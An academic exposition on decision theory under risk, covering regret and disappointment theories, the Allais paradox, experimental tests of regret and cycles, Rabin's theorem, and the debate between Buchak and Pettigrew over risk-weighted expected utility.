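The first score must be positive, or she would not take the sure 100. The bracket must then be positive too, which means that one large difference must weigh more than the two smaller ones that add up to it do together. They present these two conditions as necessary and sufficient, but the bracket must also be large enough to cancel the first score. With a first score of 0.001, the bracket must exceed about 0.011. Here it is 1.69 − 1 − 0.09 = 0.6, which is well above that.

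Laciana and Weber also fit a regret theory to the Allais pattern, using a third arrangement. In effect, the 500 option in the second pair pays on balls 1–10 and the 100 option pays on eleven other balls, so the two never pay out together. Our agent's score for the 100 option is then 0.11 × 1 − 0.10 × 1.69 = −0.059, so she takes the 500 option. Laciana and Weber call this version equivalent to the original problem. It is equivalent under expected utility, where only the probability of each payoff matters, but under regret theory it changes the choice.

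| How the second pair works | Score for the 100 option | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, with payoffs as in Allais's table | +0.001 | 100 option |
| Separate urns | −0.052 | 500 option |
| One ball, with no ball on which both pay | −0.059 | 500 option |

An observer who records only the probabilities therefore can't predict what a regretful agent will choose. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that people follow expected utility more often when the lotteries appear in matching columns. They assume the lotteries are still independent and conclude that regret did not affect these people's choices. But if people read each column as a single event that determines the outcome of both lotteries, regret theory predicts that they will follow expected utility more often.

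Loomes and Sugden's theory satisfies the sure-thing principle even with independent draws, because Q(0) is 0 and so states in which the options pay the same never affect the comparison, however many urns there are. The theory can still produce the Allais pattern with two urns because the principle doesn't apply to the two choices. A state is then a pair of balls, and the second pair of options is no longer the first pair with its common payoffs changed. The agent instead violates independence and the assumption that options offering the same chances of the same payoffs are interchangeable. This explanation differs from Baccelli and Mongin's suggestion, in a footnote, that the theory can produce the pattern because it need not satisfy the sure-thing principle when draws are independent.

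### How regret produces cycles

The rule can also leave the agent with no ranking of her options. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three options, with the numbers representing utilities.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Comparing A with B gives differences of −1, −1 and 2. With Q(d) = d|d|, the score is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so she chooses A over B. Comparing B with C gives differences of −1, 2 and −1, and comparing C with A gives 2, −1 and −1. The score is 2/3 in both cases, so she also chooses B over C and C over A.

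Each option offers an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so any theory based only on the chances of each payoff predicts that she is indifferent. But she compares the payoffs state by state. A is slightly worse than B in two states and much better in the third, and she prefers A because the one large difference outweighs the two small ones.

If she can choose from all three options at once, Gollier's rule compares each payoff with the best payoff in that state, which is always 3. All three options then carry the same chances of the same regrets, so they tie. She may therefore pick A from the full menu even though she rejects it when C is the only alternative, which violates contraction consistency.

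A dealer could try to exploit the cycle by charging her a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and so on until she is broke. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), extend the theory to larger sets of options and show that an agent who follows their version can't be exploited this way. The scheme works only if she treats each swap as a separate choice between two options. Once she considers all three together, her pairwise choices no longer determine what she does.

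Cycles are avoidable in one special case. If each option has its own draw, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that the rule gives a consistent ranking when Q(d) is proportional to aᵈ − a⁻ᵈ for some number a above 1. Apart from the straight line of expected utility, no other form does so in general. The comparison between two options then splits into separate values, one for each:

V = (average of aᵘ) / (average of a⁻ᵘ).

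With a = e⁴ and the same utilities as before, V is about 2,981 for the sure 100 and 2,485 for the 500 option in the first pair. In the second pair, it is about 7.7 for the 100 option and 21.1 for the 500 option. The agent makes the Allais choices, and her choices follow a ranking. But the number V assigns to each gamble doesn't depend on the alternatives, so an observer who sees only her choices has no particular reason to call her motive regret. If a single draw determines the outcomes of all the options, the same Q makes her choices cycle again.

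### Disappointment

The person who drew ball 11 in the second pair consoled herself by thinking that she would probably have got nothing anyway. She was comparing her payoff with what the same gamble might have paid on other balls, which is disappointment rather than regret.

Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, suggests that winning $10,000 may be more pleasant as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. People may therefore pay a premium to avoid disappointment, and may care how a lottery is resolved.

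The gambler in the earlier example, who lost an extra 0.4 for each unit below the expected payoff, would take the 500 option both times. She valued each extra unit of money equally, so the chance of 500 would outweigh her loss from disappointment. Suppose instead that the agent has the utilities used for regret and loses k for each unit by which her utility falls short of its expected level. For the 500 option in the first pair, the expected utility is 1.02. Getting 100 leaves her 0.02 short and getting nothing leaves her 1.02 short, so the average shortfall is 0.89 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1.02 = 0.028. The table gives the values for k = 0.8.

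| Option | Expected utility | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, 100 option | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First pair, 500 option | 1.02 | 0.028 | 0.998 |
| Second pair, 100 option | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.032 |
| Second pair, 500 option | 0.13 | 0.117 | 0.036 |

She takes the 100 option first and the 500 option second. The zero on ball 11 is 1.02 below what she expected in the first pair but only 0.13 below it in the second. This is the contrast called regret in the usual reply. She makes the same two choices for any k between about 0.71 and 1.05.

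Baccelli and Mongin also obtain the pattern from a theory of Bell's, measuring disappointment as the shortfall from each option's expected payoff (100, 139, 11 and 50). Their conclusion that disappointment can produce the pattern is correct, but it depends on averaging over outcomes. They instead compare the options by their worst outcomes, which doesn't work for the second pair. At worst, the agent gets nothing from either option, but she falls 11 short with the 100 option and 50 short with the 500 option. If she looked only at worst outcomes, she would take the 100 option again, whereas the pattern requires her to take the 500 option.

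The result also depends on what the agent compares each payoff with. Laciana and Weber use the best payoff the same gamble could have given. With that comparison, disappointment proportional to the gap doesn't produce the Allais pattern. In both pairs, switching from the 100 option to the 500 option raises the best possible utility from 1 to 1.3 and expected utility by 0.02. If the agent loses k for each unit of the gap, the 500 option's advantage is 0.02 − 0.28k in both pairs, so she chooses the same way in each. To get the pattern, Laciana and Weber need disappointment to grow more and more slowly as the gap widens.

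Faruk Gul's *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (1991) uses the value of the gamble itself as the comparison point. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the sure sum the agent finds equally good. If V is the utility of that sum, then

V = expected utility − β × (average amount by which outcomes fall below V).

V appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. In the first pair, the 500 option has V = 1.02/(1 + 0.01β) when β is at least 2, and this falls below the 100 option's value of 1 once β exceeds 2. In the second pair, V is 0.11/(1 + 0.89β) for the 100 option and 0.13/(1 + 0.90β) for the 500 option, and the 500 option has the larger V for any β. With β = 3, the 100 and 500 options have values of 1 and 0.990 in the first pair and 0.030 and 0.035 in the second, so Gul's agent also shows the Allais pattern.

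Both theories violate the sure-thing principle over money, because changing the payoff on balls 12–100 changes what the agent expects. That changes how bad it is to draw ball 11, even though ball 11 pays the same as before.

### Can a theory keep both the axiom and the pattern?

Baccelli and Mongin argue that defenders of expected utility can't explain away the Allais choices by redescribing the outcomes once they replace labels such as "0 with regret" with an actual theory. In their analysis, adding regret preserves the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce the Allais pattern, while adding disappointment produces the pattern but violates the principle.

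But the defender applies the principle to outcomes that include regret or disappointment, not to money alone. We should therefore test it on those outcomes.

Adding regret to the outcomes does not explain the Allais choices if a single ball determines the payoffs of both options. On balls 1–10, one option gives "100 when I could have had 500" and the other gives "500 when I could have had 100". On ball 11, they give "100 when I could have had 0" and "0 when I could have had 100". These four outcomes are the same in both pairs of options. On the remaining balls, the two options in each pair give the same outcome as each other, even with regret included. The sure-thing principle therefore still forbids the Allais pattern, and anyone who shows that pattern in this set-up must care about something other than this kind of regret.

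Adding disappointment to the outcomes removes the dilemma. In the first pair, balls 12–100 give "100, as expected" under the 100 option and "100, slightly less than expected" under the 500 option. Because these outcomes differ, the principle no longer links this choice to the second one. The agent in the table above values each gamble at the average of its utilities minus a penalty for any shortfalls. She therefore maximises expected utility over the enlarged outcomes and satisfies the axiom, while still making the Allais choices.

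Baccelli and Mongin would find this unsatisfying, because the axiom survives only by placing no constraint on the two choices. They want it to require the second choice, given the first. The axiom alone can't do that, but the rest of the theory can. If k were above 1, the agent would turn down a free ticket with a small enough chance of a prize, because the likely disappointment would outweigh the hope of winning. If we rule that out, k is at most 1, and with the utilities above, any k in that range high enough to produce the first choice also produces the second.

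More seriously, enlarging the outcomes again makes some of the necessary gambles impossible. Savage's theorem requires preferences among acts that assign any outcome to any state, but no gamble can pay "100, as expected" on ball 11 and "500, as expected" on every other ball. Unless the agent has preferences about such gambles, the observer has to assume the expected utility formula instead of deriving it from choices.

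The enlarged axiom still rules out some choices that people could make. Suppose four states are equally likely, and the sums are small enough that each pound is worth the same to the agent.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Risky | £60 | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Steady, then risky | £30 | £30 | £60 | £0 |
| Risky throughout | £60 | £0 | £60 | £0 |

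Every option has an expected payoff of £30, so a payoff of £0 is always £30 below expectation. The enlarged outcomes in states 1 and 2 therefore stay the same when the common payoffs in states 3 and 4 change. The sure-thing principle then requires someone who prefers "Steady" to "Risky" to prefer "Steady, then risky" to "Risky throughout". If she takes the certain £30 in the first choice but "Risky throughout" in the second, she violates the principle even with her disappointment included in the outcomes.

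## What have experiments found when they look for regret in choices?

An experimenter can change what someone might regret without changing the chances of any payoff. If people care only about money and disappointment, this should not affect their choices, so if their choices do change, regret may be the reason.

### Learning what the other option paid

Suppose an agent can take £45 for certain or gamble on a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. She values each pound at 1 and loses 0.3 for every pound she knows she missed. If she gambles and loses, she knows she missed £45, so the gamble is worth 50 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 45 = 43.25. If the experimenter tosses the coin only when she gambles, the sure £45 is worth 45, and she takes it. Suppose instead that he tells her he will toss the coin in front of her whatever she chooses. If she takes the £45, she has an even chance of learning that she missed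 another £55, which lowers its value to 45 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 55 = 36.75. She therefore gambles, although the money on offer has not changed.

Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues tested this idea in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996) by varying whether people expected to learn the result of the option they turned down. In *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997), Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie used investment decisions and the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In both settings, expecting to learn the result of the rejected option changed people's decisions and could make them take more risk. A third experiment found that learning this result affected how much regret people felt and what they chose next.

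Regret aversion is therefore different from a general dislike of risk. Inman and Zeelenberg found that consumers chose a riskier alternative more often when they expected feedback on it, and less often when they expected feedback on the safer one. Curiosity doesn't explain this well. In the coin example, a curious person has a reason to gamble only if she wouldn't see the toss otherwise, so announcing that the coin will be tossed whether or not she gambles should make her less likely to gamble.

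*Consequences of regret aversion in real life* extends the findings beyond the laboratory with four studies comparing two Dutch lotteries. People who don't buy a State Lottery ticket have no number to check, but the Postcode Lottery uses postcodes as ticket numbers, so people who don't play can find out that they would have won. The comparison is a less clean test than the laboratory ones because neighbours share a postcode. Someone may buy a ticket to avoid being the only person on the street without a prize, a motive closer to envy than to regret.

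The feedback effect is good evidence that people value something besides money, but Loomes and Sugden's formula does not predict it, because their agent feels regret whether or not she finds out what she missed. Theories based only on payoffs and probabilities can't explain it either. An enlarged outcome can explain the effect only if it includes what the agent learns, so that "£45, having learned that the gamble would have paid £100" is a different outcome from "£45 when the gamble would have paid £100".

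### Pairing the same payoffs differently

Regret theory also predicts that people's choices will depend on which payoffs of the two options occur together, or their correlation. Suppose one ball drawn from 100 numbered balls decides both of these bets.

| First arrangement | Balls 1–20 | Balls 21–40 | Balls 41–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| Safer bet | £50 | £50 | £0 |

| Second arrangement | Balls 1–20 | Balls 21–60 | Balls 61–100 |
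|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| Safer bet | £0 | £50 | £0 |

Each bet offers the same chances of the same payoffs in both tables. But if we square each difference and keep its sign, as before, and value every pound equally, the long shot's score rises from 0.2 × 50² − 0.2 × 50² = 0 in the first table to 0.2 × 100² − 0.4 × 50² = 1,000 in the second. Someone who hates large regrets should find the long shot more attractive in the second table, where turning it down could mean missing the whole £100.

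Early tests supported the prediction. Starmer and Sugden (1989) studied the common ratio effect, in which many people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when the experimenter divides both chances of winning by the same number. Their design separated the effect of the probabilities from that of how the two gambles' payoffs lined up. Some problems used real losses as well as real gains. Changing how the payoffs lined up shifted choices in the direction regret theory predicts.

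However, rearranging payoffs usually also changes how many columns a payoff appears in. The safer bet's £50 appears in two columns in the first table and only one in the second. If people give a payoff more weight when they see it more often, they will move towards the long shot in the second table even if they feel no regret. This effect is called event-splitting, and it means that a payoff's weight depends on how many separate states it occurs in, as well as on their total probability.

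The experimenter can control for this by splitting balls 41–100 into two columns in the first table and balls 21–60 into two columns in the second. Both tables then have four columns, and in each the safer bet pays £50 in two columns and nothing in the other two. If the shift towards the long shot disappears, event-splitting caused it.

Starmer and Sugden separated the two effects in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) and concluded that event-splitting was largely responsible for the earlier results, including those that had seemed to support regret theory. Humphrey confirmed this under both complete and incomplete information in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (1995). Enlarging the outcome is a poor way to explain event-splitting, because few people would say they value "£50, printed in two columns" more than "£50, printed in one". It is more natural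 to treat the effect as a mistake about how likely the £50 is.

In salience theory, people give extra weight to states where the contrast between payoffs catches their attention. In the first table, the contrast between £50 and nothing on balls 21–40 stands out more than the contrast between £100 and £50 on balls 1–20, which favours the safer bet. In the second table, the contrast between £100 and nothing stands out at least as much as anything on the safer bet's side. Salience theory therefore predicts the same shift as regret theory, but the cause is a change in attention rather than in how people value the outcomes. An observer who found a real correlation effect in this direction still could not tell from it whether to add regret to the outcomes.

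Experiments on salience theory seemed to find that the correlation between options' payoffs affects choices. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, tested this in two settings and found that event-splitting largely explained the recent results. After controlling for event-splitting, they found no consistent evidence that correlation mattered.

*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) describes a choice task designed to classify subjects by which of three types of response to correlation they showed. Overall, choices depended on correlation, but in the opposite direction from the one regret and salience theory predict. A minority of subjects accounted for this pattern. In the example above, these people would move towards the safer bet in the second table.

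A regret function could describe this minority, but it would have to flatten as the gap between payoffs widens, whereas the Allais pattern with separate urns requires it to get steeper. Current evidence gives an observer little reason to assume that most people have the kind of regret that Loomes and Sugden used to explain the Allais choices.

### Measuring the regret function

In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010) looked for regret more directly, by inferring both utility and the regret function Q from each person's choices. Every choice depends on both, so to separate them they used the trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe had introduced in 1996 to measure utility in other theories.

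The first part finds sums of money that are equally spaced in utility:

1. Choose an event with probability 1/3. One option pays €20 if it happens and €16 if it doesn't. The other pays x₁ if it happens and €11 if it doesn't.
2. Find the x₁ that makes the person indifferent. For her, going from €20 to x₁ on the event exactly makes up for going from €16 to €11 otherwise.
3. Replace €20 with x₁ in the first option and x₁ with x₂ in the second, leaving €16 and €11 alone. Find the x₂ that makes her indifferent again.
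4. Repeat until there are five steps.

Regret theory implies that ⅓ Q(u(x₁) − u(20)) = ⅔ Q(u(16) − u(11)) at the first indifference. At the second, u(x₂) − u(x₁) replaces u(x₁) − u(20) and the right-hand side stays the same. Q therefore has the same value at both differences, and because Q always rises, the differences must be equal. The observer can find these equal steps in utility without knowing anything else about Q.

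The second part uses these steps to measure Q. One option pays x₄ if an event with probability p happens and €20 otherwise. The other pays x₃ if the event happens and z otherwise. The first option is one step better if the event happens, and the experimenter varies z until this advantage exactly makes up for the option's disadvantage when the event doesn't happen. If Q is set to 1 for one step, Q for the gap between €20 and z is p/(1 − p).

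The researchers did this twice for each of 54 students in Barcelona, with different amounts and probabilities in the first part. Each option paid different sums on the two events, so event-splitting could not affect the results. The table gives the average gaps as a share of the five-step range, so one step is 0.20.

| p | Q of the gap | Gap if Q were straight | First measurement | Second measurement |
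|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2/5 | 2/3 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3/5 | 3/2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

In the first measurement, a disadvantage less than twice as large counted three times as much, whereas under expected utility it would have to be three times as large. Judged by the area under the curve, Q bent upwards for 37 people and downwards for four in the first measurement, and upwards for 41 and downwards for five in the second. Utility was close to a straight line on average. An observer who fitted expected utility to the same people's choices might have mistaken some of their regret for diminishing marginal value.

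But these answers may not reflect regret, because Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory also explains them, without any comparison between options. For gambles with no losses, the theory replaces the probability of the better payoff with a weight. The weight that fits each answer is the gap divided by the gap plus 0.20. For the first measurement, this gives weights of 0.35, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.63 for probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/5 and 3/4. Prospect theory assumes that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and such people would therefore look as if they hated large regrets.

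Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the theories by setting p to 1/2. Regret theory then predicts that z equals x₁, whereas prospect theory predicts that z is lower than x₁ if people give a probability of 1/2 a weight below 1/2. The averages were €30.7 and €32.2 in the first measurement and €25.9 and €26.7 in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant.

In practice, we can learn little from this check. The researchers had excluded seven people whose answers to this question were too far from regret theory's prediction, and four more from the first measurement. The implied weight for a probability of one half was 0.47, and a straight line between the first measurement's weights for 2/5 and 3/5 gives 0.48, so prospect theory fits the check about as well as regret theory does.

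The size of the steps is also hard to explain. In the second measurement, the event had a probability of one half and the fixed sums were €17 and €13. Q then drops out of the equation, so each step must be worth as much as the €4 between €13 and €17, but the average step was about €8.3. Since utility was almost linear between €20 and €61, a euro would have to be worth about twice as much between €13 and €17 as just above €20. It seems more likely that the search procedure, which began at a random sum up to €20 above the last one, raised some answers.

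The method also describes groups better than individuals. The average curvature of Q was similar in the two measurements, but the correlation between people's first and second scores was only 0.02, so an observer could not use the first score to tell who was especially averse to regret.

### Looking for cycles

Prospect theory can't explain cycles, because it gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternative. Regret theory can, as the earlier three-option example showed. Salience theory also allows them, because the weight it gives a state depends on which two payoffs the person is comparing.

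Some evidence for cycles came from preference reversals, in which people choose a likely modest prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. This might be a cycle involving the two gambles and a sum of money, or people might simply set prices differently from how they choose. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, removed the prices and asked only for choices between pairs. One of their ten sets of options was this:

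| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose £0, £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 0, 10, 17 and 30. If an agent squares the differences in utility, B beats A by 36, C beats B by 10.6 and A beats C by 50. Agents who give large differences extra weight can cycle in this direction but never in the other.

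Each of 200 people saw five sets and played one randomly selected choice for real. Ninety-eight cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite one, 11 in both and 72 in neither. Loomes and colleagues argue that random slips would produce the two cycles equally often, so slips can't explain the difference.

That argument works only if people's rankings are spread evenly. In the set above, 42 of 100 people chose as if they ranked C over B over A. If someone with that ranking slips when choosing between A and C, their choices form the predicted cycle. Across all ten sets, 577 response patterns were one slip away from the predicted cycle and 219 were one slip away from the opposite cycle. If every choice were equally prone to slips, we would expect very roughly 2.6 predicted cycles for each opposite one. There were actually 169 predicted cycles and 35 opposite ones, a ratio of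 4.8. Slips could therefore account for much of the imbalance, though probably not all of it.

In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden repeated the original experiments. They found the same imbalance and showed that event-splitting did not cause it. This makes the cycles better evidence for regret than the early correlation effects.

A later test should have produced many more cycles if regret theory were right. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, pointed out that a set of gambles which makes one person cycle may not work for another with a slightly different utility function. They therefore used the trade-off method to find equal steps in utility for each of 54 students in Rotterdam, and built 14 sets of three gambles from each student's own steps. For someone whose steps matched the group's averages,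 one set would have looked like this, with each column equally likely:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €76 | €76 | €46 |
| B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| C | €61 | €61 | €76 |

In each pairwise choice, one option is two steps better in one state and one step worse in the other two. Anyone whose Q bends upwards should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Q bent upwards for 35 of the 50 people left after exclusions, but they rarely cycled. Depending on the set, between 6% and 20% of people cycled in one direction or the other, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Averaged over the 14 sets, the predicted cycle appeared about 4% of the time and the opposite one about 6%.

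To check whether errors in measuring the steps could have hidden the cycles, Baillon and colleagues simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory but made mistakes. Cycles made up more than 25% of the simulated responses under every set of assumptions, and about half under the more realistic ones. The real data showed one sign of regret, among people whose curves differed clearly from a straight line. Those with more upward-bending curves produced more of the predicted cycles, but none of them cycled more than three times.

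The two experiments differ in ways that might matter. Everyone in the 1991 experiment played a choice for real, while each Rotterdam student had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, which may have left them with less to regret. The Rotterdam researchers also measured Q with two-outcome gambles but tested it with three-outcome ones, which are harder to compare. But regret theory should apply to both, and the students' choices were not random.

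Prospect theory predicted those choices better, using weights that the researchers calculated from the same answers they had used to measure Q. Its fit was imperfect, and clearly wrong in some sets. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent regret they measured came from how people treated the payoffs and probabilities within each gamble. An observer who wants to explain these choices by counting more than the payoffs as part of the outcomes should therefore look first at features of the gamble itself, such as its risk.

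## Can risk itself be part of an outcome?

On the orthodox account, people have no attitude to risk beyond their attitude to payoffs. Someone who takes £30 for certain over an even chance of £100 must value the first £30 more than the next £70. Economists call this risk aversion and measure it by how sharply her utility function for money flattens. Critics have long objected that this measure combines how much she wants more money with how she feels about leaving it to chance.

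The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman values every pound equally, but values a chance p of a prize at only p² times the prize. An even chance of £100 is then worth £25 to her. As with the gambler who hated shortfalls, an observer who uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method will mistake her caution for diminishing marginal value, and will infer the curve u(x) = √(x/100). This curve correctly predicts how she values any gamble between a single prize and nothing, such as an even chance of £40, which is worth £10 to her. It fails when the worst payoff is better than nothing. For a gamble with even chances of £25 and £100, it predicts a value of £56.25. But she is sure of the first £25 and discounts only her chance of the other £75, so the gamble is worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = £43.75 to her.

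A defender of the orthodox account can ask how anyone knows that she values every pound equally. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, concede that people may not be able to compare the value of the 61st dollar with the value of the 30th without thinking about gambles.

Matthew Rabin's theorem of 2000 avoids this problem because it relies only on choices and the assumption that utility never rises more steeply as wealth grows. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she is, then on the orthodox account the next $11 are worth no more to her than the last $10. Each dollar is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar 21 places below it. If we divide her wealth into blocks of $21, each block above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so everything she could ever win is worth at most 11 times the first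 of these blocks. Below her present wealth, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it, so the nearest eight, which total $168, are together worth more than 12 times that same first block. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning any sum, however large. Stefánsson and Bradley cite a tighter calculation that puts the loss at $145.

Few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but one version of the theorem doesn't assume that they would. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $300,000 must, when she has $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Armendt says in *On Risk and Rationality* that the theorem strongly suggests that the shape of the utility curve can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

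The theorem also assumes that the outcomes are levels of total wealth. If the observer describes them as gains and losses instead, "losing $10" can have the same utility whether she is rich or poor. The observer then can't infer anything about larger sums from her refusals, so the case against the orthodox account depends on how the observer describes the outcomes.

The woman who discounts chances values an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at −10 + 0.25 × 21 = −$4.75, so she refuses it. But she accepts an even chance of losing $145 or winning a prize if the prize is above $435.

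### Changing the rule

She follows a simple case of risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. List an option's payoffs from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or better. The value of the option is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with what she is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, as p² is, she weights the worse results more heavily than expected utility does.

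In Buchak's own model of the Allais problem, nothing has a utility of 0, the smaller prize 1 and the larger prize 2, which Thoma and Weisberg find plausible. With r(p) = p², the options have these values:

- first pair, 100 option: 1
- first pair, 500 option: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- second pair, 100 option: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- second pair, 500 option: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She takes the 100 option in the first choice and the 500 option in the second. Raising her chance of at least 100 from 99% to certainty adds 0.0199, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

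The weights resemble those of prospect theory, and in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* Buchak presents her theory as a generalisation of one that John Quiggin published in 1982. Her agent doesn't misjudge the odds, though, and r describes how much the agent cares about what happens in the better states compared with the worse ones.

An observer can measure the three attitudes separately if an agent's choices satisfy Buchak's axioms. If she would rather bet on one event than another, she thinks it more likely. The observer can infer her utilities from trade-offs. The equal steps in utility that Bleichrodt and colleagues measured for regret theory are also equal here, because the weights stay the same as long as the payoffs keep their order. Once he knows her utilities, he can work out r from the sure sum that she values the same as a gamble. If she accepts £25 for an even chance of £100,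 and £50 is halfway in utility between nothing and £100 for her, then r(0.5) = 0.25. This method assumes that the outcome is money, as the orthodox account did.

### Changing the outcomes

Paul Weirich proposed in 1986 that the observer should keep expected utility and count an option's risk among its consequences. An agent who takes the 500 option runs a risk whichever ball comes up, so the enlarged outcomes are "500, after running that risk", "100, after running that risk" and so on. *Risk's place in decision rules* (Weirich 2001) uses the same idea against Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who had departed from expected utility to handle gambles with indeterminate probabilities. Weirich argues that expected utility can handle these gambles if the possible outcomes include everything relevant.

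Suppose the agent has Buchak's utilities and measures risk by the standard deviation of an option's utility, which is roughly how far the result typically lies from its average. Each unit of risk lowers her utility by 0.3. Since this reduction applies in every state, we can subtract it from the average. In the first pair, the 500 option is worth 1.09 − 0.3 × 0.319 = 0.994, less than the sure 100. In the second, the 500 option is worth 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.020, more than the 100 option's 0.11 − 0.3 × 0.313 = 0.016, so she makes the Allais choices.

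But she would also turn down a free ticket with a 5% chance of winning 100, because she would dislike the risk more than she would value the chance. An observer who adds risk to the outcomes therefore also needs a way to measure it, and a familiar measure gives absurd results.

The observer must also find out how much the risk matters to the agent. In *Risk as a Consequence*, Weirich (2016) argues that whether to count consequences broadly or narrowly depends on whether we evaluate options from preferences alone or also from probabilities and utilities defined independently of those preferences. The observer can attribute to risk any caution that the agent's utility for money doesn't explain, but only if he can learn that utility from something other than her choices between gambles.

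Richard Pettigrew's version builds the cost of risk out of Buchak's theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference her theory allows. A blog post of his, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), gives the construction. An enlarged outcome is a payoff paired with the option that produced it. Its utility is the utility of the payoff for certain, multiplied by

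s = [r(chance of this payoff or better) − r(chance of a better payoff)] / (chance of this payoff).

The 500 option in the first pair then looks like this.

| Payoff | Probability | Utility for certain | s | Utility of the enlarged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.9901, the same as before. The method works for any gamble because s times the probability of a payoff equals that payoff's weight in Buchak's formula.

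Pettigrew rejects Buchak's formula because he thinks an option's value should estimate the utility it will bring, and that valuations like hers are poor estimates. Suppose a fair coin settles two bets, one paying 100 units of utility on heads and the other 100 on tails. With r(p) = p², Buchak's agent values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so her squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. Valuing both at 50 would have given 5,000. Buchak replies that this score counts errors about good and bad results equally, while her agent cares more about getting the bad ones right. She also holds that we need decision theory to rank options, not to forecast how they will turn out.

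### Too many utility functions, or none

Buchak had argued in her book that no such redescription could succeed. Either it allows too many utility functions or it leaves none.

If outcomes are pairs of payoffs and options, and the observer may give them any utilities he likes, too many utility functions fit the agent's choices. "500 from this option" can't result from any other option, so choices between other options don't constrain its utility. Suppose the observer wants a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 to have a value of 0.02. He can give winning a utility of 0.2 and losing a utility of 0, or winning −0.7 and losing 0.1. He can also change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to keep the value at 0.02. Such an observer learns nothing from one choice that would help him predict the next.

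To avoid this, the observer can fix the utilities with a rule based on each payoff's place in the order from worst to best. Buchak objects that ties can leave no consistent answer. Suppose a gamble has four prizes with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and their utilities when received for certain are 3, 5, 5 and 6. If the observer lists the second prize before the third, he multiplies its utility by (0.7² − 0.5²)/0.2 = 1.2. If he lists it after the third, he multiplies its utility by (0.6² − 0.4²)/0.2 = 1.0. Both lists run from worst to best, so the same enlarged outcome has a utility of both 6 and 5.

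Pettigrew avoids the conflict by treating the tied prizes together. Their joint factor is (0.7² − 0.4²)/0.3 = 1.1, so each has a utility of 5.5 whichever order they are taken in. Buchak accepts that this answers her original argument. For any agent who satisfies her axioms, his rule also yields a single probability function and a single enlarged utility function, once the scale and zero point for sure payoffs are chosen.

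Her new objection is that this choice should be harmless but isn't. In the same gamble, the enlarged utilities of the worst, middle and best prizes are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which puts the best prize last. Subtracting 5 from the utility of every sure payoff doesn't change the agent's choices among gambles, but the enlarged utilities become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, which puts the best prize first. If there is a fact about which of these results the agent would rather have, Pettigrew's numbers can't be measuring it.

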